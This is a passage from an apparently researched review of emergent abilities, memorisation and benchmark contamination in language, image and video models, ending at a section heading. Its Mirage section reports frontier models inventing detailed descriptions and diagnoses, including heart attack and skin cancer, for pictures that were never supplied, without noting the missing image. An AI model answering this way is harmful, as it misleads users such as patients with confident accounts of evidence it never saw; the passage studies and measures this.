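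Their result counts against both sides of the earlier debate. The two groups remained under a smooth score, so the scoring does not create the difference between models that can do the task and models that can't. But the size at which a jump appears is not the minimum size for the ability. Some three-layer models could already add longer numbers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

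Training a large language model hundreds of times was too expensive, so the researchers approximated it with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset each model's last attention layer and output layer to random values, then trained it further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some of the smaller model's runs scored near 0% and the rest scored 25% or more. All the larger model's runs scored around 25% or more. Guessing achieves 25% on four-option questions, so the split mostly reflects whether a model learned to reply with a valid option, rather than how much it knows about subjects such as history or law.

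The erratic timing that Baherwani and colleagues found in small text models is consistent with this. All ten runs succeeded only at their two largest model sizes. Timing is not always so hard to predict. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports a formula that predicts when induction heads form, based on the length of the training texts and the number processed at once. These attention heads let a model continue a repeated pattern. The formula held across three seeds. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that, across six model sizes with three seeds each, the exact timing varied but models always learned easy tasks before hard ones. A change can therefore be sudden and still predictable, although "emergent" usually implies that it is both sudden and surprising.

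### One ability behind many

Wei and colleagues plotted arithmetic results from prompts that all contained solved examples. A larger model might do better because it is better at arithmetic or at using the examples.

Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) argue for the second explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* After more than 1,000 experiments, they conclude that supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. Further training on written instructions, which most chatbots receive, also makes larger models better at following a prompt, and Krakauer and colleagues include this in the same argument. Researchers can test the idea by removing the examples from the prompt and using models without instruction training. If the jump in performance disappears, the model needed that help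 to do the task.

This reduces the number of abilities that need explaining, but in-context learning still needs an explanation. Nobody designed the early language models to learn from examples in a prompt, and video generators can now do it to some extent as well. Lu and colleagues also worked with models from 2024 or earlier. Their warning against overestimating what language models can do was reasonable for those models, but we can't apply it to current ones without repeating the experiments.

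### Why larger models learn rarer tasks

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes that size helps because tasks compete for space in a model, and in small models the common tasks take up that space.

They first worked this out for a simple network that learns several tasks at once and has room for *N* features, meaning pieces of information that it extracts from the input. The best such network keeps the *N* features with the highest utility, which is

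utility = how often the task appears × how much the feature reduces the error on that task

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the training data and a rare one 5%, and that in each task the features are worth 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A feature's utility is its worth multiplied by its task's share of the data. The common task's first five features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, while the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features uses them all for the common task, and a network needs room for a fifth to learn anything about the rare one. More training would not help the smaller network, because it already has the best solution for its size.

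The team then tested the idea on language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They inserted two invented tasks into ordinary training text, in which the model had to compare or add arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order. They varied how often the tasks appeared, from about 1,000 examples in every batch to one example every ten batches. Each task had only 10,000 possible examples, and the researchers held back half for testing. Larger models did much better on the tasks that appeared rarely, including on the held-out examples.

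Measurements during training suggest how this happens. Training on a rare example adjusts a small model's weights, but training on ordinary text then shifts the same weights in other directions before the next rare example arrives. A larger model keeps more of the adjustment and builds on it. The team compared the direction of the updates from ordinary text with the direction that would help the invented task, on a scale where 0 means unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely between batches in a model with 20 million parameters. It was almost exactly 0 in one with 1 billion, so ordinary text hardly disturbed what the model had learned. The models also learned the task less well when the researchers inserted 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in each batch, although the total was the same.

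If this explanation is right, a task that only large models can do may be rare in the training data. Developers could then teach it to a smaller model by adding examples, which may be cheaper than training a bigger one. Huang and colleagues don't claim that this fully explains scaling, and they did not test models above 4 billion parameters.

### Images and video

Almost all of this research concerns text. Wei and colleagues mention one early multimodal model, the 80-billion-parameter Flamingo, which set records on six tests of answering questions about images. They do not count its abilities as emergent because its scores rose smoothly with size.

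CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, provides a clearer candidate. If someone draws a red circle around part of a photograph, larger versions of CLIP concentrate on that part and smaller ones don't. *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* (2025) traces this ability to web pictures that already had red circles and matching captions, and argues that the ability to read text inside images likewise develops from training pictures that contain text. The red circle ability is emergent in the sense that it appears only in larger models, but they learned it from their training data. It also fits Huang and colleagues' account, since such pictures are presumably a small part of the web.

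Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes, up from 14% for Veo 2, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because the two models may differ in training data and method as well as size. The improvement also looks larger because of the scoring rule, which counts a maze as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If all the mazes were equally hard, Veo 2 would solve about 1.5% on a single attempt and Veo 3 about 14%, so both would usually fail.

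*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using a continuous score where possible, separating easy items from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing the solved examples, and looking for internal changes that come before the visible jump. These checks would apply equally well to images and video.

### Memorisation grows with scale too

Even a jump that passed all those checks would not show how the model gets its answers. Krakauer and colleagues compare it to a computer program that does nothing useful until the programmer writes the last loop. The program's performance then improves suddenly, but nobody would say that anything had emerged. They argue that language models take in huge amounts of structured knowledge from their training data, unlike water molecules, which freeze into ice by following a few simple rules. The more the data already contains, the less surprising a new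 ability is. They add that claims based on jumps depend on the assumption that the abilities are new, general and independent of memorised data, which nobody has conclusively verified.

Memorisation is a particular problem because it also increases with model size. Wei and colleagues cite studies in which larger models were more likely to reproduce passages from their training data. Recall can even produce a sudden jump, by the same arithmetic as before. If a model remembers each token of a 50-token passage with probability 0.95, it recites the whole passage correctly 8% of the time. At 0.99 the figure is 61%, and at 0.999 it is 95%. If a test's questions had leaked into the training data, scores could therefore stay flat and then climb steeply as models grow, even if the models had gained no general ability. A smooth curve doesn't rule out memorisation either, since models can memorise steadily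 more test items as they grow.

Memorising examples may also be a step towards a general ability. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model that retains rare examples for longer is more likely to find the rule that connects them. They could tell memorisation from a general ability because they had invented the tasks, knew which examples each model had trained on, and tested it on examples it had not seen. Outsiders studying a commercial model's scaling curve usually have only the scores.

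## Evidence from the training data

Examining a model's training data is the surest way to find out whether a high score comes from recall. Some researchers search the data for test questions, and some add test questions to it on purpose. Others train small models on data they made themselves, so that they know exactly what is missing from it.

### Searching for leaked questions

When a model's training data is public, an auditor can search it for long runs of words that also appear in a test. Most leading developers keep their data secret, so in their March 2026 audit of MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, Reddy and Karmakar searched the web instead. They took nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 513 in all, and searched for the opening words of each. They counted a question as contaminated if the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's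 eight-word sequences.

By this rule, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated, from 10.3% in the humanities to 18.1% in science and technical subjects. The highest rate for a single subject, 67% in philosophy, comes from six questions out of nine. Developers could therefore have collected the contaminated questions from the web, though the search cannot show that any developer did. Reddy and Karmakar also estimate that contamination adds about four percentage points to MMLU scores. They calculated this rather than measuring it, multiplying the average score by the contaminated share and by a fixed factor of 0.4 from earlier work (0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 ≈ 0.04).

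To test closed models more directly, the researchers hid one of the wrong options, told the model which option was correct, and asked it to write the missing one. A model that has never seen the question should rarely reproduce the exact wording. Five of the six models did so for 13% to 21% of the questions, which is hard to explain without some prior exposure to them. Some of these matches may still be guesses. For example, if the visible options are "True, True", "False, False" and "True, False", a model can infer that the fourth is "False, True".

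The headline figure, that 72.5% of questions show signs of memorisation, is much less reliable. It includes every question for which a model reproduced half the words of the hidden option or filled in one word missing from the question. A model can often guess the missing word from the rest of the sentence, so the baseline, a word picked at random from the whole vocabulary, is far too low. Running the same test on newly written questions would have given a fairer baseline.

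The sixth model, DeepSeek-R1, never matched a hidden option exactly but reproduced at least half of the option's words 77% of the time. Reddy and Karmakar conclude that it had stored the questions in a compressed form. However, it got only 29% of a separate set of MMLU questions right, which is barely better than chance and implausibly low for such a strong model. The scoring software may have misread its answers. A long passage of reasoning could easily contain half the words of an option without matching it exactly.

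### When the question includes a picture

Text matching is less useful for visual tests. A resized or recompressed copy of a picture has different values for almost every pixel, so an exact comparison misses it. Software that looks for similar pictures will find more copies, but it will also return different photographs of the same place. Text matching can also miss a reworded caption, which may share no long run of words with the original. The parts of a test item can leak separately, for instance if the question was in the language model's training text but the picture was not in the training data.

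In *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of contamination in the models' answers. Their system, MM-Detect, uses two tests. For multiple-choice questions, it moves the correct answer to a different position, which should lower the score of a model that has memorised "B". For captions, it hides a key word and asks the model to fill it in with the help of the picture, then repeats this with a version of the caption that has been machine-translated into Chinese and back. A model that has memorised the original caption should do worse on the reworded one.

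The tests covered 12 models and five datasets. On multiple-choice questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score dropped the most, from 70.3% to 65.0% on the training questions of ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Developers can legitimately train on those questions. On the ScienceQA test questions, the same model lost 2.4 points, and most other models' scores barely changed. On captions from COCO, an old and widely used collection, GPT-4o lost 3.7 points.

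Song and colleagues conclude that contamination is widespread and worse in older benchmarks. Their caption results fit poorly with the claim about older benchmarks. The two largest drops, 5.7 points for Phi-3-vision and 5.3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, were on a collection they had included because it was new.

They also count a drop as small as 0.2 points as minor leakage, though a drop of that size is well within chance variation. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, lost 1.1 points on 2,000 ScienceQA questions. Moving the answer options turned about 254 right answers wrong and 232 wrong answers right, a difference of 22. If each of those 486 changes were equally likely to go either way, a difference of about 22 would be typical.

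The test can also miss real leaks. When the team retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B with 1,340 ScienceQA test questions in its training data, its accuracy on those questions rose from 61% to about 70%. Moving the answer options then lowered its accuracy by only two to three points. The model kept most of the gain, evidently because it had remembered the right answers and not just their letters.

### Facts a model has stored but cannot recall

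Filling in a hidden option tests recall, and a model may fail it even though it learned the item. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. After removing facts that a reader could guess from the preceding passage in the article, they counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given that passage. They counted it as recalled only if the model correctly answered four questions without the passage. For the Oasis fact, two questions were about where the band first played and two were about which band first played at the Boardwalk.

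The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. When they had to answer immediately, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of them. Letting them reason first reduced this to 11% or 12%. The standard is strict, since one wrong answer out of four counts as a failure. Gemini 3 Pro failed more often on facts from rarely visited pages, though it had stored nearly as large a share of these as of facts from popular pages (94.5% against 99.5%). It recalled 63% of the stored rare facts and 85% of the stored popular ones.

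Models also did worse when a question reversed the order in which the article gave the fact. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. The disadvantage disappeared in multiple-choice format, so the models could recognise answers that they could not produce.

This is a problem for audits, because many of the tests that people worry about are multiple choice. Training on a question might let a model pick the correct answer even if it can't write out a hidden option. The percentages also may not apply to test questions, because a fact on Wikipedia usually appears on many other pages, while a test question may appear in the training data only once.

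### Planting a leak

Outsiders can't check an audit's results against the truth because they don't know which models are really contaminated. Researchers can create known cases by deliberately training models on test questions. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, trained two vision-language models on the questions of two visual tests, MMStar and RealWorldQA, for one, two or three passes. They then altered the pictures so that a different option became correct. In one picture, a speed limit sign changed from 35 to 45 while the rest of the road stayed much the same.

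To make each picture, they chose a new answer at random and asked GPT-4o to describe the scene so that it fitted this answer. An image generator then redrew the picture from the description and the outlines of the original. People removed pictures whose answer was unclear, which left 440 of RealWorldQA's 765 questions and just under 500 of MMStar's 1,500. The scores on MMStar were:

| Model | Original pictures | Altered pictures |
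|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, clean | 37.8% | 69.3% |
| after one pass through the test | 41.8% | 33.3% |
| after three passes | 50.7% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, clean | 62.0% | 78.2% |
| after one pass through the test | 89.9% | 60.4% |
| after three passes | 99.0% | 56.0% |

The clean models did better on the altered pictures than on the originals, because the detail that mattered was often larger and clearer, while the contaminated models did worse. After three passes over the leaked test, Qwen2-VL answered nearly every original question correctly but only 56% of the altered ones, well below its score before the leak.

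Park and colleagues flag a model as contaminated if it scores lower on the altered pictures than on the originals. This rule doesn't require a clean copy of the model for comparison, which outsiders rarely have. It flagged every contaminated version in the table, while each of the existing methods they tried missed some. One version of LLaVA, which had also been trained on MMStar three times, scored 54.3% with the options in their usual order and 55.6% when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right in every rotation of the options. A shuffling test would therefore have passed it as clean.

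The drop also appeared when the team repeated the experiment with pairs of real photographs that have different answers to the same question, so it is not a side effect of generated pictures. LLaVA scored 98.6% on the photographs it had trained on and 53.1% on their partners, while a clean copy scored about 66% on both.

They also tested whether rewording would hide a leak. They had GPT-4o rewrite the questions to share as few word sequences as possible with the originals, then trained LLaVA on the new versions. Its score on the original MMStar questions rose to as much as 62.4%, higher than after training on the exact wording. A search for matching text would have missed this leak. Testing with altered pictures still detected it, though with some versions the score dropped by only one to four points.

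The method may fail when drops are this small. Clean LLaVA gained 31 points on the altered MMStar pictures, so a slightly contaminated copy could lose most of that gain and still pass. In the most realistic experiment, the team mixed RealWorldQA into a training set of 665,000 examples and trained LLaVA on it for one pass. The model scored 51.8% on the original pictures and 50.0% on the altered ones, a difference of eight questions. The leak had not raised its score on the original pictures, where clean LLaVA got 52.1%. Frontier models' training data probably contains many test questions in this form, scattered among a vast number of other examples. These models memorise more readily than a model with 7 billion parameters, so it is hard to say how much a similar leak would help them.

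### With and without a single example

A leak of a whole test says little about any one item in it. To measure how far a model has memorised a particular example, researchers can train one model with it and another without it, then compare the two. They have done this for models like CLIP, which learn to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. Wang, Boenisch and colleagues (2026), in *MultiMem*, describe an earlier measure called CLIPMem:

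CLIPMem = A(model trained with the pair) − A(model trained without it)

Here A measures how well a model matches the picture to its caption. It is the similarity between the two, minus the picture's average similarity to unrelated captions, minus the caption's average similarity to unrelated pictures.

Suppose the pair is a photograph of a dog with the caption "a dog in a park". Both models will match the photograph and caption well, because they have learned about dogs from other examples, so CLIPMem will be near zero. Suppose instead that the caption is "quarterly sales meeting", a match that a model could only learn from this example. The model that trained on the pair might give it a similarity of 0.7, and the other model 0.2. If all the averages are 0.1, A is 0.5 for the first model and 0 for the second, so CLIPMem is 0.5.

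Training a new model for every example would take too much compute, so researchers train one pair of models. They give one group of examples only to the first model, another group of the same size only to the second, and the rest to both. They can then use the pair to score every example in the first group.

MultiMem extends the measure of memorisation to models that also take in sound and video, by comparing all the parts of an example at once. Wang and colleagues found that the most memorised examples were those with barely related parts, such as a dog paired with a sales meeting. They also tried adding noise to these examples during training, or training the finished model further without them. Memorisation fell by up to 20%, and the models got better at tasks such as finding the right clip for a description, so memorising these examples had been limiting the models' general ability.

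The method defines memorisation precisely, but it requires retraining the model, so outsiders cannot apply it to a commercial system. It also measures how strongly a model matches a pair, which is a simpler task than answering a question.

### Physics from known videos

Training a model from scratch also lets researchers test it on situations they know it has never seen. Kang, Yue and colleagues did this in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), using simulated videos of balls that roll, fall and collide. Their video generators had between 22 million and 456 million parameters. In the simplest task, the model was given three frames of a ball moving at constant speed and generated the rest of the video. The team then compared the ball's speed in the generated video with the correct speed.

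When the ball's speed and size were within the training range, a model with 310 million parameters had an average error of 0.012. The measuring method alone has an error of 0.010, so this is close to perfect. Outside the range, the same model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A smaller model's error there was 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

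The models did better on new combinations of familiar objects. The team used eight kinds of object, such as balls, bars and jars, and put four kinds in each scene along with a red ball. That gives 70 possible combinations, and they kept ten of these for testing. People judged 67% of the largest model's videos physically implausible when it had trained on six combinations, 18% when it had trained on 30, and 10% when it had trained on 60. The number of training videos also grew tenfold from the smallest set to the largest, so this experiment alone cannot show whether variety or quantity caused the improvement.

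A model trained only on fast balls tended to speed up slow ones, which were outside its training range. When the team added mirror images of the training videos, so that balls also rolled the other way, a slow ball would sometimes turn round after the first few frames. Kang and colleagues think these errors arose because the model was copying the training video most similar to the new one, even if the ball in it moved in the opposite direction.

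In another experiment, the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares. When tested, the model turned blue balls into blue squares and red squares into red balls in all 1,400 cases. By repeating the experiment with other pairs of features, the team found that the models kept colour most faithfully, followed by size, speed and then shape. This may help explain why objects in generated videos often change shape.

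When the training videos left out a narrow range of middle speeds, the models usually made medium-speed balls move at the right speed. When the missing range was wide, they made those balls move too fast or too slow. A model trained on closely spaced examples can therefore look as if it has learned the law of motion when it is only interpolating between them.

### How later experiments change the picture

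In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on image generators. They trained small models to draw simple shapes from numerical instructions, then asked for values missing from the training data.

| Skill | Training range | Trained values | Untrained values inside the range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a circle | radius of 5 to 20 pixels | 100% | 96.8% | 51.5% |
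| Position | a central square | 100% | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Rotation of an arrow | 45° to 315° | 100% | 100% | 68.0% |
| Number of circles | 2 to 7 | 100% | not tested | 52.5% |

As in Kang's study, the models did much worse outside the training range, and extra training images made no clear difference. But Sethi and colleagues also compared them with a rule that always copies the nearest training value. For size, the model did better than this rule at every radius outside the range except one. It could draw circles somewhat larger than any it had trained on, which copying cannot explain.

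The rotation score is an average over ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Four of the resulting models could turn the arrow accurately to every untrained angle, while three made large errors near 0°, the angle furthest from the training range. Zhao and colleagues' text models split in much the same way when they learned to add.

The model's design also had a large effect. Models that worked directly on pixels got 51.5% of the sizes they had not been trained on right, compared with 7.1% for models that first compressed the image. Kang's models worked on compressed video, so compression may explain some of their failures.

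Sethi and colleagues also separated variety from quantity by fixing the total number of training images and varying how many combinations of colour and shape they covered. Covering more combinations improved the models' drawings of combinations they had not seen, but adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently help. When each shape had appeared in only two colours, the models got about 40% of the new pairings right, and with six or more colours they got them all right. Among the exceptions, models asked for a certain number of a certain shape mostly drew the shapes touching, even after training on three-quarters of the combinations.

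*ViDecide* (2026) gives a more favourable result for video. The models trained on Sokoban puzzles with at most three boxes, which the player pushes to marked squares, and the test puzzles had four or five. Another test used FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots, on a larger board than any in training. Models that generated all the frames together solved almost none of the test puzzles. Models that generated one frame at a time solved 32% to 51%, and further training on their own videos raised this to between 38% and 74%.

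Kang's models also processed all the frames together, so some of their failures may come from that choice too. The puzzles differ from the rolling balls, though, because a five-box puzzle needs only a longer sequence of moves the model has already seen, while a ball at an untrained speed needs motion that never appeared in training.

### Captions in languages without captions

In their 2025 paper *Florenz*, Spravil, Houben and Behnke tested whether a vision-language model can combine two skills it learned separately. They trained models with 0.4 billion to 11.2 billion parameters to describe pictures in English and German, and to translate from English into German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The models never trained on picture descriptions in the last four languages, so the ability to describe a picture in Spanish, for example, would be emergent in the sense that nobody trained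 them for it.

The team first measured the models' loss on correct Spanish and Chinese descriptions. They fitted it with the formula

loss ∝ P^(−0.16) × S^(−0.04)

where P is the number of parameters and S the number of training steps. Doubling the size of the model therefore cuts the loss by about 10%, while doubling the training cuts it by only 3%. For English and German descriptions, doubling either one cuts the loss by about 10%. Size mattered more than extra training for the combination that the models had never seen.

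When the team asked for a description in Spanish, however, the models wrote in English or German. They produced Spanish only when the researchers supplied the opening words, "La imagen muestra" ("The picture shows"). With this help, the four models, from smallest to largest, scored 1.7, 5.6, 24.1 and 26.6 for similarity to human descriptions in the four untrained languages. The best score after further training, 46.9, is not evidence of emergence, because that training included descriptions in every language.

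The big jump between the second and third models may not be due to size alone. The two larger models use Google's Gemma 2 to write their answers, while the smaller ones use a different language model. Gemma 2 was trained mainly on English text, but it may have learned some Spanish before the experiment began.

The translation data also helped more than it might seem, because software had paired each English sentence and its translation with a picture that roughly matched the English. The models had therefore seen Spanish sentences next to relevant pictures, which is close to seeing Spanish descriptions. *Scaling laws of emergent multilingualism in vision-language models*, the Lamarr Institute's announcement of the study's later version, calls the translation data purely text-based, so the researchers may have changed the data or the announcement may be simplified. Either way, the models were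 combining a known task with a known language, and Kang's and Sethi's models also did best at recombining familiar elements.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

None of these methods shows which documents led a model to a particular answer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, for two language models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which approximate how the probability of an answer would change if one document counted slightly more in training. In simplified form,

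influence of document d on answer a ≈ ∇log p(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(d)

The term ∇log p(d) is the change to the model's weights that would make the document more probable, and ∇log p(a) is the same for the answer. H describes how sensitive the training loss is to changes in the weights. The influence is large when learning the document would move the weights in a direction that makes the answer more probable. Researchers can use this formula to estimate a document's influence without removing it and retraining the model.

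The team ranked about five million training documents by their influence on the model's answers to factual questions and simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line. The most influential documents often contained the answer to a factual question but rarely the answer to a mathematical one. For the mathematical questions, they tended to show how to do that kind of calculation, with worked examples or code. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers, while each factual question had its own set of influential documents.

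This is some of the best evidence that language models can learn a method from their training data and apply it to new numbers, but it has limits. The five million documents were a small sample of the training data, so the rest may have contained the answers to some of the mathematical questions. The problems were also simple, and the models worked only with text. A model that learns a procedure from worked examples also still needs those examples in its training data.

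### From small models to frontier ones

Kang's largest model had 456 million parameters and Sethi's had about 306 million, far fewer than the largest current systems. Their training data was also much narrower. A commercial video generator has trained on objects of many sizes and speeds, so most requests will fall within the range of its examples, where even the small models did well. That alone could make it seem to understand motion, and its failures would appear mainly in unusual scenes.

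Some evidence suggests that larger models share these weaknesses. When Sethi and colleagues asked eight existing text-to-image models for shapes of a given size, number, position or rotation, none followed the requested size, and the best drew the right number of objects 58% of the time. *World Models* (2026), a survey from June, concludes that current video generators reproduce patterns associated with physical behaviour, such as objects falling, but do not enforce physical laws. Neither paper repeats the small-model experiments at scale, because nobody outside the companies knows which sizes, numbers or motions the commercial models trained on.

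The finding most likely to carry over is that varied training data helps models handle new combinations. It appeared in both videos and still images, and Sethi's team showed that it did not depend on having more data. The failures outside the training range are less certain to carry over, because they changed with the model's design and even with its random starting point. Gemini Omni 1.1 partly succeeded with invented colour rules, which also suggests that examples in a prompt can take a large model somewhat beyond what it learned in training. Kang's and Sethi's experiments did not test this.

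## Tests of whether the model uses the image

In a blind test, researchers ask a question without its picture to find out whether the picture is needed. If models still do better than guessing, they must be getting part of the answer from the wording, the answer options or a memory of the test. Outsiders can run this test without knowing anything about a model's training data.

Since the first large collections of questions about photographs appeared in the mid-2010s, researchers have run blind tests, in which a model answers without seeing the image. Early tests showed that a program could do well just by learning common answers, such as "tennis" when the question was about a sport. One remedy was to pair each question with two similar photographs that called for different answers. The problem came back with large language models, which know much more than those early programs did. The 2024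 paper that introduced MMStar reported that models could score 42.9% without the pictures on MMMU, a set of college-level questions in 30 subjects (cited in Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *Baby Vision*). To avoid this problem, MMStar includes only questions that its creators judged impossible to answer from the text alone.

### Descriptions of pictures that do not exist

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford, March 2026) reports how frontier models answer questions about a picture when the picture is missing and nobody tells them so. The researchers wrote 200 questions, such as which type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, in 20 categories and sent each one as plain text. If a question also made sense without a picture, they added a sentence asking the model to answer from the image. GPT-5 then checked whether each reply mentioned the missing picture or expressed any doubt.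 The researchers call a reply that does neither a mirage.

Every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Testers often add an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, because it improves scores when there is a picture. Without one, the instruction made mirages more common, and most models produced them 90% to 100% of the time.

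The models invented specific details. When asked about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a crowd and read out a Texas number plate. Different models gave different details for the same question, so they were probably making them up rather than remembering a particular test picture.

The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a missing chest X-ray, brain scan, ECG, tissue slide and photograph of a mole, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but more answers named a disease, including heart attack and skin cancer. The prompt falsely stated that there was one attachment, so the test imitates an upload failure that goes undetected, which is a real danger. It is weaker evidence of what happens when a patient forgets to attach a photograph. Models detected the missing picture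 more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the API, until the researchers added the same false line.

Asadi and colleagues could see no clear difference between these descriptions and the ones that models write when they do have a picture. An explanation full of visual details is therefore poor evidence that the model used the image. (Some researchers try to tell the two apart with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations.)

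### How much of the score remains

The team then ran four models, with and without images, on six established tests. MMMU-Pro and Video-MMMU cover academic subjects, Video-MME covers videos in general, and VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM cover radiology, microscopy and medicine. For each model and test they calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Averages for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99% and were highest on the medical ones.

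These ratios are higher than they would be if they allowed for guessing. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random among *m* options on the rest. Its score *s* is then

s = k + (1 − k)/m

which gives

k = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

On MMMU-Pro, which has four options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% without images and 76.0% with them, so its mirage score was 63%. Correcting for guessing with the formula lowers these scores to 31% and 68%, so the model kept about 45% of its corrected score without the images.

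Asadi and colleagues did not make this correction, but they published enough counts to make it for three models on three tests. We calculated the last two columns ourselves.

| Test | Model | Without images | With images | Share kept | Share kept, allowing for guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (4 options) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
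| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (5 options) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA (5 options) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

The correction lowers the average share from 63% to 47%, which is still high for tests meant to measure vision. MMMU-Pro had even removed the questions that text-only models could answer at the time, but newer models can evidently answer many of the rest.

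Two of Gemini 3 Pro's entries in the "share kept" column are below 50%. This conflicts with one of the study's main claims, that every model's score without images was larger than its gain from adding them, which would put every entry above 50%. The claim may be based on a different run of the test.

The comparison between the two Gemini models is more encouraging than the study's conclusions suggest. Adding the images raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores by 17 to 19 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 36 to 40. The newer model did better with images and worse without them, so its improvement on these tests didn't come from better guessing. Part of the difference in gains may be because Gemini 3 Pro more often replied that the picture was missing, which the scoring would have counted as wrong.

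Guessing matters even more on VQA-RAD, whose 430 questions all have yes or no answers. A model that scored 70% with the images and guessed at random without them would keep 71% of its accuracy. Guessing probably explains some of the high ratios on medical tests. Asadi and colleagues suggest that models also keep their accuracy because medicine depends heavily on how common each condition is, and models have learned those frequencies from text.

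The prompts also pushed the models towards answering. On five of the six tests they required the model to choose exactly one option, and on all six they mentioned an image or video as if it were there. The researchers argue that a well-behaved model would refuse and ask for the missing picture. But a model that picks an option is following the prompt, so the blind scores are better evidence of whether the questions can be answered without the image than of whether the model is honest. The 200 questions without any instructions are a fairer test of honesty.

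### A radiology test that needs no X-rays

Much of the information in a test can lie in patterns that nobody notices when reading the questions one at a time. To find out how much, the Stanford team removed the X-rays from ReXVQA, the largest public set of questions about chest X-rays, and trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 of its questions. They then tested the model on ReXVQA's private test questions.

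The Qwen2.5 model beat every frontier model in the comparison on ReXVQA and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. The researchers found its explanations comparable to the official ones, and sometimes could not tell the two apart. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 about nine months before ReXVQA appeared, so the model is unlikely to have trained on the questions earlier.

The radiologists were at a disadvantage because they had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source. As far as anyone knows, the frontier models had not either. Someone who studied those questions would learn, for instance, which findings the question writers tend to use as wrong options and whether the right answer is usually the longest. These examples are only illustrations, because the study does not identify the patterns that the small model used. Asadi and colleagues suspect that such patterns are common in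 questions that language models helped to write, since those models' writing has recurring patterns of its own.

The text model's result means that a high score on ReXVQA is no evidence that a model can read chest X-rays if that model has trained on similar questions. Developers often train on the public part of a test before reporting their score on the private part. This protects against memorised answers but not against learned patterns, because the private questions have the same patterns as the public ones.

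### Telling the model to guess

Test makers often look for questions a model can answer without the image by telling it that there is no image and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with leaving the image out without telling the model. They gave GPT-5.1 the same questions from MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA both ways. For the guessing version, they added a line saying that the image was gone and asking for the model's best guess and a reason.

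Accuracy fell on all three tests. GPT-5.1 did better without the warning in 23 of the 30 MMMU-Pro subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. If the warning made no difference, a split at least that lopsided in the same direction would occur by chance about once in 2,000 times.

The researchers conclude that the model has two ways of working. It reasons cautiously from the text when it treats the image as missing, but also draws on hidden patterns in the test when it behaves as if there were an image. They found some support for this in a separate experiment, where Gemini 3 Pro did better on questions without their images if the prompt named the test they came from. The model may have learned what answers in that test tend to look like, or trained on some of the questions.

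There are simpler explanations for the drop. Inviting a model to guess may lead it to put less effort into a question, and the added line also asked for a written reason, which changes the task. The experiment used one model and one wording, so it can't show which explanation is right. Whichever is right, a test maker who screens questions by asking a model to guess will miss some that the model could have answered without the picture. MicroVQA used this kind of check to screen for clues in the wording, and GPT-5.1 still got 44% of its questions right without the images.

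### Removing the questions that models answer blind

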